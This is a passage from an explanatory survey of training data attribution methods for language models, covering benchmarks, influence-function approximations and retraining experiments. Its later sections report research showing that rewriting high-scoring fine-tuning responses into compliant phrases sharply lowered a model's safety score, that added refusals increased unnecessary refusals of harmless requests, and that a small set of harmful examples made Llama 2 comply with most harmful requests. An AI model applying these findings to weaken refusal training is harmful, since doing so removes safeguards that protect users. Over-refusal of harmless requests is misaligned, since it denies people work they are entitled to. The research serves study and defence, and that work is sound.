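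### Facts are harder to isolate

The same researchers applied the procedure to facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", using a benchmark called BEAR. They considered only facts whose two entities are named together at least ten times in the training data, and counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first under all three wordings of the question. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions.

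Removing the sentences that were supposed to have taught the facts lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the 5.6-billion-token model. On Wikipedia, the model trained on the full data had learned about 660 of the 3,221 eligible facts. The model trained without those sentences got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right.

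The filtered model also got about 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker competition between answers, as when removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model more likely to give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Training noise is another possible cause. The two models started from the same weights but were trained on their data in independent orders, and the researchers trained only one of each. If noise produced some of the 158 gains, it probably also produced some of the 261 losses, and the answer key is wrong for those facts.

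Precision at ten was at most 26% on Wikipedia and 35% for the other model, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. Of K-FAC's top-ten sentences on Wikipedia, 19% named both entities and 66% named only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. The precision figures are strict because they count a sentence naming only one entity as a miss, even when the filter had removed it as possible support.

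### Invented facts

If a fact exists only in the fine-tuning data, we know where the model learned it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, for which Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on two kinds of made-up knowledge. One set of documents describes functions that always return the same value and have names that are new to the model. The other describes rules for sending objects to queues, such as a rule for stalled vehicles. The queries use wordings that appear in none of the training documents.

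This set-up lets the researchers change one feature of the data at a time. They varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. They also added distractors, documents in the same format as the query but about an unrelated function. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N supporting documents that are among the N documents with the highest scores. With 50 facts and no distractors, random scores would give a recall of 0.02 for any N.

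With one document per function, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents per function, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC to 0.45. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every N and also lowered EK-FAC's. The other gradient-based methods never exceeded 0.35 on functions, and none exceeded 0.32 on queue rules. The number of facts mattered less. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and rule attributes are distinctive words. All figures are averages over three seeds.

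### When either of two copies is enough

Some of the decline with more documents per fact would remain even if the scores were exact. Suppose the training data contain two copies of a document, A and B, either of which is enough to teach a fact. Let the measured quantity be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

| Copies in the training data | Measured quantity |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
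| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

The contribution of A is the result with both copies minus the result without A, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The contribution of B is also 0. But removing both changes the result from 1 to 0, so the contribution of the pair is 1. Individual contributions of 0 therefore don't show that the documents were irrelevant, and if a developer deleted both because of those scores, the model would not learn the fact.

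A better estimator or more seeds wouldn't help, because zero is the correct value for each copy. The comparison has to change, either by removing the copies together or by averaging A's effect over random halves of the data. B is missing from half of these subsets, so A's average effect is 1/2. Averaging works less well as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, each matters only when the other nine are absent, so its average effect is 1/512.

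The copies need not be identical. The benchmark's documents state each fact in different words, and a capital city may appear in thousands of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted repeated sentences from their main corpus because duplicates cause problems for attribution, but their method caught only exact repeats.

If 50 documents teach the same function, removing one probably changes almost nothing, so an attribution score close to zero may be a good estimate of that document's contribution. The benchmark still counts the document as missed if irrelevant documents outrank it. That is appropriate if the user wants to find everything that taught the function, but not if they want to predict the effect of deleting one document.

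### The loss and the averaging over tokens

Yu and colleagues traced much of the low recall to two routine choices in computing the scores. One is the loss used for the gradients. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the first with respect to p is −1/p and the slope of the second is −1/(p(1 − p)), so

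cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

When the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A model that has learned a fact well is likely to be confident about the token that states it, so that token adds almost nothing to the document's score. Less predictable but irrelevant tokens add more. In one document about a queue rule, item names had the highest cross-entropy scores, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under log-odds, the words stating the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

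The other choice is to average over all the tokens in a document, which can hide a strong signal from one token. Suppose the irrelevant tokens' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the one informative token has a score of 5. In a document of 100 tokens, the sum of the irrelevant scores has a standard deviation of about 10, so an extra 5 is easy to miss. But the largest of 100 irrelevant scores is typically only about 2.5, so the informative token stands out if the method uses only the highest scores.

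Yu and colleagues tried both changes on Grad-Dot, which multiplies query and document gradients without correcting for curvature. With distractors and 50 documents per function, recall was 0.01 under the usual choices. Keeping only each document's ten highest token scores raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all versions of the data, the combination raised recall by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (Grad-Dot) percentage points.

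Without the factor 1 − p, the modified score no longer estimates a document's contribution, because the influence function is derived using the gradient of the training loss, which includes that factor. Dropping it keeps a document's score high after the model has learned the fact, which helps when many documents teach the same thing. The modified score may be better for finding the documents that jointly support a fact, but worse for predicting the effect of removing any one of them.

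A retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, supports changing the loss to log-odds. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest number of removals, using log-odds increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds and keeping only the top ten tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Once the methods used log-odds, selecting tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so its benefit seems to depend on the documents. The best number of tokens also differed between the two invented tasks, and an investigator without an answer key would have no obvious way to choose it. All the invented facts had one-token answers, so longer replies remain untested.

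### Simple baselines

BM25's success on the invented facts depends on the supporting documents sharing distinctive words with the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced that overlap by changing names in the supporting documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned a consistent but false fact. Across three language models, BM25 then placed 24% to 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 49% to 63% for the cosine similarity between gradients. Supporting documents in earlier benchmarks often repeated the query's words, which favoured BM25 and explains much of the conflict between published comparisons.

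Gradient methods did not always do best, even with the names changed. On the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, plain gradient products recovered only 0.23 of the supporting documents, less than BM25. Cosine similarity between gradients reached 0.626, about the same as the 0.625 for Rep-Sim, which compares internal representations and needs much less compute.

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. They scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, Rep-Sim scored 0.76, the gradient method LESS scored 0.70, and EK-FAC scored 0.61. WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.83 without access to the Llama model.

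The gap widened when the researchers added safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data. Rep-Sim fell to 0.60, LESS to 0.48 and EK-FAC to 0.33, while WildGuard barely changed, at 0.82. The attribution methods gave high scores to refusals as well as unsafe answers, since both respond to harmful requests. A developer who deleted the top-scoring examples could remove the data that taught the model to refuse.

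In the third task, the methods chose training data. Jiao and colleagues took a partly trained model with 1 billion weights, continued its training on each selection for 200 steps, and averaged its accuracy over seven tests:

| Selection method | Accuracy from the earlier checkpoint | Accuracy from the later checkpoint | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73% | 49.83% | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49% | 50.26% | 1 |
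| Rep-Sim | 47.54% | 50.23% | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56% | 50.26% | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76% | 50.13% | 1.13 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73% | 50.63% | 1.07 |

MATES uses a small separate model to predict each document's influence. All the methods beat random selection, but by about one point at most. Gradient similarity did practically no better than BM25 and used eleven times the computation. These figures are somewhat favourable because they come from the best setting of a parameter that adds randomness to make the selection more varied. With a poor setting, some attribution methods did worse than random selection.

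Gradient methods also did poorly at selecting fine-tuning data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three random selections of fine-tuning data gave accuracies of 59.4%, 60.2% and 60.9%. LESS gave 60.0%, which is indistinguishable from chance here, and gradient similarity gave 58.4%, while a weighted version of Rep-Sim reached 62.4%. The LESS scores may still carry information about individual examples. The highest scorers may include many examples that teach the same thing, and the redundancy that hides one document's contribution also limits how much a second similar document can add.

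### Same test result, different ranking

Two methods can get similar results on a test without finding the same data. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth compared the scores of 12 methods directly. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, three use word overlap, and two use separate text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and fact tracing. They then compared the scores on 1,000 documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and task.

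One of their measures tests how well the difference between one method's scores for two random documents predicts which of the two another method ranks higher. Guessing would score 0.5. Only pairs of methods of the same kind consistently exceeded 0.75. Among pairs of different kinds, only those matching word overlap with text embeddings exceeded 0.65. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The methods grouped together in fairly similar ways across models and tasks, so the disagreement is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

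Schoenegger and Roth found that some pairs of methods did well on this measure despite a low average rank correlation over all the documents. Simple gradient methods predicted the pairwise choices of a curvature-corrected method, even though their rank correlation with it was almost zero. They suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the whole ranking, and that this may explain why different kinds of method perform similarly in practice.

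The high predictability may have a less favourable explanation, because they fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule could reverse the order of the scores. A method that ranked every pair backwards would therefore count as perfectly predictable. Without reversals, agreement on 75% of pairs means a Kendall's tau of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, well above zero. Predictability can be high and the average correlation near zero if the two methods agree on some queries and give opposite orders on others. Someone who used one method in place of the other would then sometimes pick the least relevant documents instead of the most relevant.

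Methods that rank documents differently can still get similar test results, because most tests use only a small part of the ranking. Suppose ten of 1,000 documents state a fact, and two methods both place those ten at the top but order the other 990 independently. Both have a precision at ten of 100%, yet the correlation between their rankings is only about 0.03. If each method instead placed only five of the ten documents in its top ten, their precision would still be equal, but they might have found different documents.

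Sindlinger and colleagues saw something similar when they compared ways of computing K-FAC and EK-FAC scores. One method processes queries in batches using simplified query gradients, while the others compress the gradients of both queries and training sentences. The rank correlation between the batched scores and the others ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, but the batched method's precision at ten was never more than six points below the best. The check used only 16 queries per pattern, but it suggests that a team that replaces one implementation with another because their benchmark results match could read or delete a different set of documents.

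## Do scores predict what happens when data is removed or rewritten?

A developer who has found the highest-scoring examples usually wants to do something with them, such as delete them, give them more weight or change their content. Because an influence function extends the effect of a tiny change in weight in a straight line, it predicts that deleting an example and doubling its weight will have equal and opposite effects. In the regression from the first section, which fits y = wx to A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 1), they don't:

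| Example | Estimated change in w if doubled | Actual change if doubled | Actual change if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.139 | +0.119 | −0.167 |
| B | −0.111 | −0.067 | +0.333 |
| C | −0.028 | −0.024 | +0.033 |

Deleting B moves w five times as far as doubling B does. A matters more for doubling and B matters more for deletion, so no single ranking could be right for both. The estimates rank A above B, which is right only for doubling.

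### The second-order term

To see what the straight line leaves out for a group of examples, let q(t) be the measured quantity after retraining with the group's weight reduced by a fraction t, so that t = 1 means deletion and t = −1 means doubling. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define the influence of a group as the slope q′(0). Adding the next term of the Taylor series gives

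effect of deletion ≈ q′(0) + ½q″(0)
effect of doubling ≈ −q′(0) + ½q″(0).

The first term changes sign and the second doesn't, so the two effects are no longer equal and opposite. The second term is non-zero both because the model's weights don't change linearly with the data and because the measured quantity doesn't change linearly with the weights.

The weights follow a curved path because deleting examples also removes their share of the curvature H, which the influence formula holds fixed. Suppose we delete both A and B. The influence estimates add up to −1/36, but w falls from 7/6 to 1, a change of −1/6. The estimate is too small in size because the formula divides the combined pull of A and B by 6, the sum of x² over all three examples, but only C's share of that sum, which is 1, remains after the deletion. Adding up the exact effects of the single deletions is even worse, because the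 total, −1/6 + 1/3 = +1/6, has the wrong sign.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction for this. It equals the first-order estimate of the change in the weights multiplied by p/(1 − p) and by I − H⁻¹H_U, where p is the group's share of the data, I is the identity matrix and H_U is the group's average curvature. If the group makes up 2.5% of the data and has the same curvature as the rest, the correction is zero. But if the group supplies all the curvature in some direction, H_U is 40 times H in that direction and the correction is as large as the first-order estimate. The approximation can therefore fail for a small group if that group is the only data on some subject.

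On logistic regression with half of MNIST removed, the second-order correction raised the estimates' correlation with retraining results by more than 55%. For deep networks, Basu and colleagues found that neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates were good.

First-order estimates can rank groups well even when they get the sizes of their effects wrong. Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups from each of five data sets and retrained a logistic regression each time. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and most were made up of similar or influential examples to try to make the approximation fail. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were mostly too small. Their theoretical analysis includes counterexamples, so this agreement depends on the data sets they used and is not guaranteed in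 general.

The underestimation gets worse when a model has about as many weights as training examples, or more. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct each example's estimate for the curvature lost when that example alone is removed, then add up the estimates. In logistic regression this means dividing by one minus the leverage, the correction that worked for single deletions in the first section. The method closely tracked the results of retraining on image, text and audio data when they removed up to 5% of the examples. However, it still adds up separate estimates, so it gives +1/6 for A and B together. Their error bound assumes that different examples mostly affect different directions in weight space, which is impossible in a model with one weight.

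### Where pairs of examples interact

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for the other cause, the curvature of the measured quantity itself. Let u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i) for each example in a group S, let u_S be the sum of these over the group, and let H_f be the matrix of second derivatives of the measured quantity f. Their estimate is

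effect of deleting S ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/2n²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

The first term is the usual sum of individual influences. The second captures interactions and expands to a sum of u_iᵀ H_f u_j over all pairs of examples in the group. A pair adds a positive amount if both examples move the weights in directions that affect f similarly, and a negative amount if their effects oppose each other. If the group contains ten near-copies of a document instead of one, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

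The second-order term corrects the impossible prediction from the first section, that deleting A would reduce the query's squared error of 0.028 by 0.046. It adds back 0.019, so the new estimate is a reduction of 0.027, very close to the actual reduction of 0.028. The term can't correct the estimate for deleting A and B together, because that error comes from the predicted weight.

Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-9. They built groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch without each group, and compared predicted with actual changes in the test loss. The estimate with the extra term had the highest rank correlation in every case, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum, whose correlation was close to zero on the harder combinations. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the plain sum. These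 are small models, and nobody has run the same check on a large language model.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several changes to the same fine-tuning data in four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 training examples by their estimated effect on the average log-probability of fixed abstention replies to 300 such questions. They then took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each 2.5% of the data. If the scores are right, giving the top group more weight should make the model abstain more often, and giving the bottom group more weight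 should make it abstain less.

They then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. In separate runs, they deleted a group, doubled its weight in the loss, or kept its instructions and replaced its responses. Each replacement was either one of 80 stock refusals or one of 20 stock phrases agreeing to help. As a control, they made the same changes to random sets of the same size. Another language model judged whether the retrained models abstained on each question in a separate set of unanswerable questions. The share on which a model abstained is called abstention recall.

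Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects. They didn't reliably do more than the same change to random examples, and they sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Using other weights didn't produce a steady trend, and neither did selecting 800 or 3,200 examples. Rewriting had larger effects in the intended directions, and these generally grew with the number of examples. The results of inserting refusals were as follows:

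| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Top-scoring examples rewritten | Bottom-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Some of the gain came from abstaining more often in general. When OLMo2-7B trained on the rewritten bottom group, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. But overall accuracy barely changed, and the largest gains were on the two types of unanswerable question that the scores were based on. Rewriting random examples had relatively broader effects.

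Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests, where the advantage of choosing examples by attribution score is less clear. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, inserting compliant phrases into the top-scoring examples lowered the model's safety score from 0.841 to 0.416, while inserting them into random examples lowered it to 0.631. On the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, another test, changing the top-scoring examples this way lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, but changing random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346. Inserting refusals into the top-scoring examples raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.880. It also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

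The weak results for deletion and doubling don't prove that the scores were wrong, because training noise could easily hide a true effect of a point or two. The researchers report no repeats with other seeds for the groups chosen by score, and keeping the data order fixed doesn't remove the noise. Most of the rewriting effects on abstention are probably too large to be noise, but the gap of under two points between Gemma's bottom group and its random sets could be noise.

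The outcome also differs from what the scores estimate, which is the change in the probability of particular sentences. A model can become slightly more likely to produce those sentences without abstaining on any more questions. Measuring that probability after each deletion would show whether the influence estimates were wrong, or were correct but the predicted changes didn't affect the behaviour. Either way, deleting or doubling the selected examples was not a dependable way for a developer to change how often the model abstains.

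### Rewriting is a different change

Replacing a response removes one training example and adds another. Its first-order effect is therefore

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(old) − ∇L(new)],

where "old" and "new" are the same instruction with its original and its replacement response. The scores used to choose the examples contain only the first gradient. If the model already fits the old response well, that gradient is small and deletion does little, while an unexpected refusal may have a large gradient. Rewriting can then have a strong effect on an example whose original response hardly mattered.

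Luo and colleagues checked this by recalculating the scores with the refusals in place, using the gradients and curvature of the model trained on the original data. The scores rose, and the bottom group's scores changed from negative to positive. So an influence function can at least indicate the direction of a rewrite's effect if it is calculated with the new text.

Inserting refusals increased abstention at both ends of the ranking, regardless of the score's sign. The success of rewriting therefore doesn't confirm what the original scores predicted about reweighting. It better supports the more limited claim that high and low scores both mark instructions where a different response would have a large effect. In a comparison of selection methods for inserting refusals on OLMo2-1B, choosing the largest absolute scores worked about as well as using signed scores, while TRAK and most other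 alternatives performed much closer to random selection.

The topic of the instructions may explain much of this. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, rated the instructions at both ends of the ranking as more likely to be unanswerable than the average training example. Attaching a refusal to such an instruction teaches the model to abstain on similar questions, whereas attaching one to a random instruction often teaches it to refuse something it could have answered. Choosing the examples with the highest probe ratings was about as effective as using influence when the replacement was a compliant phrase, but much less effective when it was a refusal. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of those examples already contained a refusal, so replacing the response changed little. They didn't test an obvious alternative that needs little compute, which is to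 search for unanswerable questions whose responses attempt an answer.

An experiment on toxic text had a similar outcome. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic output from a model with 160 million weights. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%. Penalising small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 without a comparable loss of fluency. The penalty was both a stronger change than removal, because it trained the model against particular words, and a more precise one, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

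### A negative result without deletion

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a broader negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, but mostly from tests of whether scores find known data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, and looked for the harmful examples behind a harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, the top-scoring example for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92% of the time under all three gradient-based methods. When only 8% was harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3% for those methods, while RepSim, which is based on representations, remained at 98%. RepSim's advantage was smaller further down the ranking. With Mistral, its top-scoring example was harmful 96% of the time, but its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples.

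The harmful data mattered as a group. Llama 2 complied with 0.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.5% after training on harmless data alone, and 90% after training on harmless and harmful data together. But Li and colleagues never deleted the harmful examples one at a time. The 20 examples were similar, so each may have been redundant, like the duplicate documents in the previous section. If so, low scores for all of them could be correct. But redundancy wouldn't explain why a description of linear regression ranked first for a query about insider trading, so the ranking was probably poor too.

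In their closest test to retraining, they fine-tuned the models only on the examples each method selected. For classifying emotions and transforming sentences, models trained on influence-based selections did worse than models trained on RepSim's. For simple arithmetic problems, models trained on any method's selections did about as well as models trained on the full data.

One of their three explanations is that the damping is so large compared with the curvature that the corrected methods reduce to comparing gradients. That would explain why the corrected and uncorrected methods gave similar results. But it can't be the whole problem, since Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, a better approximation of the curvature, and still found deletion and doubling unreliable. Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach a proper minimum, although the influence formula assumes it does.

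The third explanation is that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved the weights by about the same distance, 0.13, with opposite results for safety. This is weak evidence against influence functions because they don't measure distance. Their factor ∇f accounts for the direction of the movement, and two steps of equal length in different directions can have very different effects. A jump from under 1% to over 90% compliance is better evidence for a different problem, which is that a slope measured at one point may not predict such a large change well.

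### Choosing what to train on next

Interactions also matter when developers use scores to choose new data. Adding a group reverses the sign of the first term in the formula of Heo and colleagues but leaves the interaction term unchanged, so each further example of the same kind helps less. Their selection method adds one example at a time and reduces a candidate's score if it overlaps with those already chosen. They used it to pick 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, separately for each of seven tasks. These are the average test scores over five seeds, including those for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

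| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| LESS | 61.17 | 41.83 |
| RDS+ (internal representations) | 61.09 | 58.44 |
| NV-Embed (text embeddings) | 61.82 | 57.97 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.85 | 52.69 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores worked worse than choosing at random. Accounting for overlap between examples, with everything else unchanged, raised the average by 9.5 points, so the individual scores contained useful information that ranking alone didn't use. However, both similarity methods beat this method on GSM8K.

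Matlin and colleagues argue more generally that the most influential past examples need not be the best ones to train on next. Data that taught a skill may add little once the model has it, and data that did nothing early on may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites. They define the value of a data change as conditional on the current checkpoint, the other data in the mixture and the remaining training budget. An attribution score is computed for a finished run, and all three will be different in the next one. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), for instance, the spread in the effects of removing 1% of the data shrank by a factor of 44 between the first and last of four training windows.

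In the regression, B mattered most to the fitted line, but a second copy of A would move the line almost twice as far as a second copy of B. The difference between adding and removing data disappears for a tiny change at a fixed set of model weights, because counting an example slightly more and counting it slightly less have exactly opposite effects. The difference matters when the change is large, the model is at another stage of training, or the new documents differ from the old ones, all of which are normal when a developer plans the next training run.

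Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to discover which properties make data useful, such as how a text is organised, and then select new data by those properties. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but it proposes a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would compute attribution scores on a 10-billion-token corpus, build a classifier that detects the property they find and takes little compute to run, and use it to select training data from a separate corpus for a model with 1 billion weights. Competing selection methods, such as filters based on perplexity, would get the same total compute. They could use the compute not needed for attribution to train longer or tune the data mixture.

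The plan calls for at least three seeds per method. To succeed, the attribution-based classifier would have to beat the best competitor on new tasks without lowering accuracy elsewhere by more than about half a point. This comparison is demanding because it includes the compute used for discovery, and the educational-value classifier that Jiao and colleagues tested already did slightly better than gradient similarity with a fraction of the compute. A reusable classifier could spread the compute used for attribution over many later runs, but only if the property it detects remains useful in data and models other than those used to find it.

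## Do scores hold when the same model is trained again?

The smallest change of setting is a second training run with the same data and recipe but a new random seed. Whether attribution scores should hold across both runs depends on what the user wants to know. Someone investigating a strange reply from a deployed model wants to know why that particular model behaves as it does. A developer who plans to change the data and retrain needs to know how the data affects models trained with this recipe, because the next run will start from different random weights and read the data in a different order.

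### One model or the whole recipe

The claims for MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, concern the first question. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed, which removes the training noise that no attribution method can predict. When they removed a random 1% of the data and retrained with everything else fixed, MAGIC's predictions reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and none did better than chance on Gemma-2B. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, since they are meant to predict the average over seeds.

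Removing even a tiny amount of data can change the course of training, so MAGIC also requires "smooth" training, in which small changes to the weighting of the data only slightly change the derivative that the method computes. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting model as the starting point is enough to make training smooth. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

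Averaging accurate single-run scores over many seeds can also answer the developer's question, but it takes a lot of computation. MAGIC needs three to five times the computation of a training run for each query, so ten seeds would need 30 to 50 times the computation of one run. Scores for the average can't replace single-run scores, because a method may predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about every individual model.

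### Predicting a whole distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues approach the developer's question directly. Their distributional attribution predicts how the outputs of many possible runs would shift if the data changed. It has three steps:

1. Train on the full data with several seeds and record the measured quantity for each model.
2. For each model, estimate how its weights would move if example z left the data, and compute the measured quantity at the shifted weights.
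3. Compare the two collections of values, by their averages, their spreads, or the distance between the two distributions.

The estimate in step 2 can come from following a quantity r, the sensitivity of the weights to the removal, through training. For gradient descent on the full data with learning rate η, each step updates it by

new r = r + η(∇L(z) − Hr).

r stops changing when Hr = ∇L(z), so it settles at H⁻¹∇L(z), which is the influence function. In the regression from the first section, the curvature H is 4 and the gradient for example A is −5/3, so r settles at −5/12. Dividing by the three examples gives −5/36, the same estimate as before. With η = 0.1, r gets within 1% of its final value in ten steps.

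The proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues from the first section extends this to training in small batches with a shrinking learning rate. If the weights settle at a local minimum, r converges to the influence function plus a part that lies along the flat directions of the loss and depends on the history of the run. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two kinds of estimate correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and the part along the flat directions barely affected the predictions.

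An influence function can therefore be right about the distribution of retrained models while being wrong about many individual ones. Suppose training is equally likely to end at either of two minima, where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Removing z raises both values by 0.05, but it also disturbs training so much that the minimum each seed reaches is independent of the one it reached before. Retraining with the same seed then changes the probability by +0.05 in half the cases, +0.65 in a quarter and −0.55 in the remaining quarter. The influence function predicts +0.05 every time, which is wrong for half the seeds but correctly shifts the distribution from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.25 and 0.85.

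The same estimate would miss a change in how often training reached each minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second proof, which treats trained models as draws from the lowest points of the loss. They rule out this case by assuming that z has the same loss at all of those points.

Their experiments fit this account. In leave-one-out tests, predictions for individual runs had a correlation near zero with the results of retraining, while the averages over seeds agreed closely. They also removed 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 to improve an image model. Choosing the images by scores averaged over ten seeds raised test accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed and retraining with that seed. Some of that advantage may come from averaging out errors in the estimates.

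### Noise larger than the effect

In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) also treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution, which they call a posterior, but they put more weight on the variance. They argue that averaging over seeds is not enough, because a user also needs to know whether the effect can be distinguished from the noise.

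They trained small image networks on 150 digits from MNIST and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with and without each training image. Each condition had ten runs, with five late checkpoints from every run. For many pairs of training and test images, the noise was larger than the average size of the effect, and pairs with a consistent effect were rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether each average effect differed from zero. A higher p-value means that noise dominates more, and these are the averages over all pairs:

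| Data | Effect measured by | New starting weights | Same starting weights, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Retraining | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| MNIST | Influence function | 0.352 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Retraining | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 0.575 | 0.484 |

If no image had any effect, we would expect an average near 0.5, so these values are more useful for comparing conditions than as literal probabilities. The comparison is clearest on MNIST, where most of the noise came from the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, noise dominated even with the same starting weights.

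Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is large compared with the noise. A single run can't show which pairs those are, so following this advice requires computing scores on several models.

### Accurate within a run, unrelated between runs

The experiments in *MathaMAGICal* test both questions on the same language models. The researchers trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, in roughly equal parts for the larger one. The arithmetic came in four data groups with equal numbers of tokens:

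- worked examples, in the same format as the test
- single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176
- procedures described in words
- short traces of computer code.

The models trained on problems that multiply and then add, but never on the reverse order. The test had 200 problems that add and then multiply. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them.

MAGIC failed when the researchers applied it to a whole run of the smaller model. The derivative it carries backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the derivative made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each value is based on only 12 retrained subsets, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The test was therefore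 too small to show whether the scores contain any information about the results of retraining.

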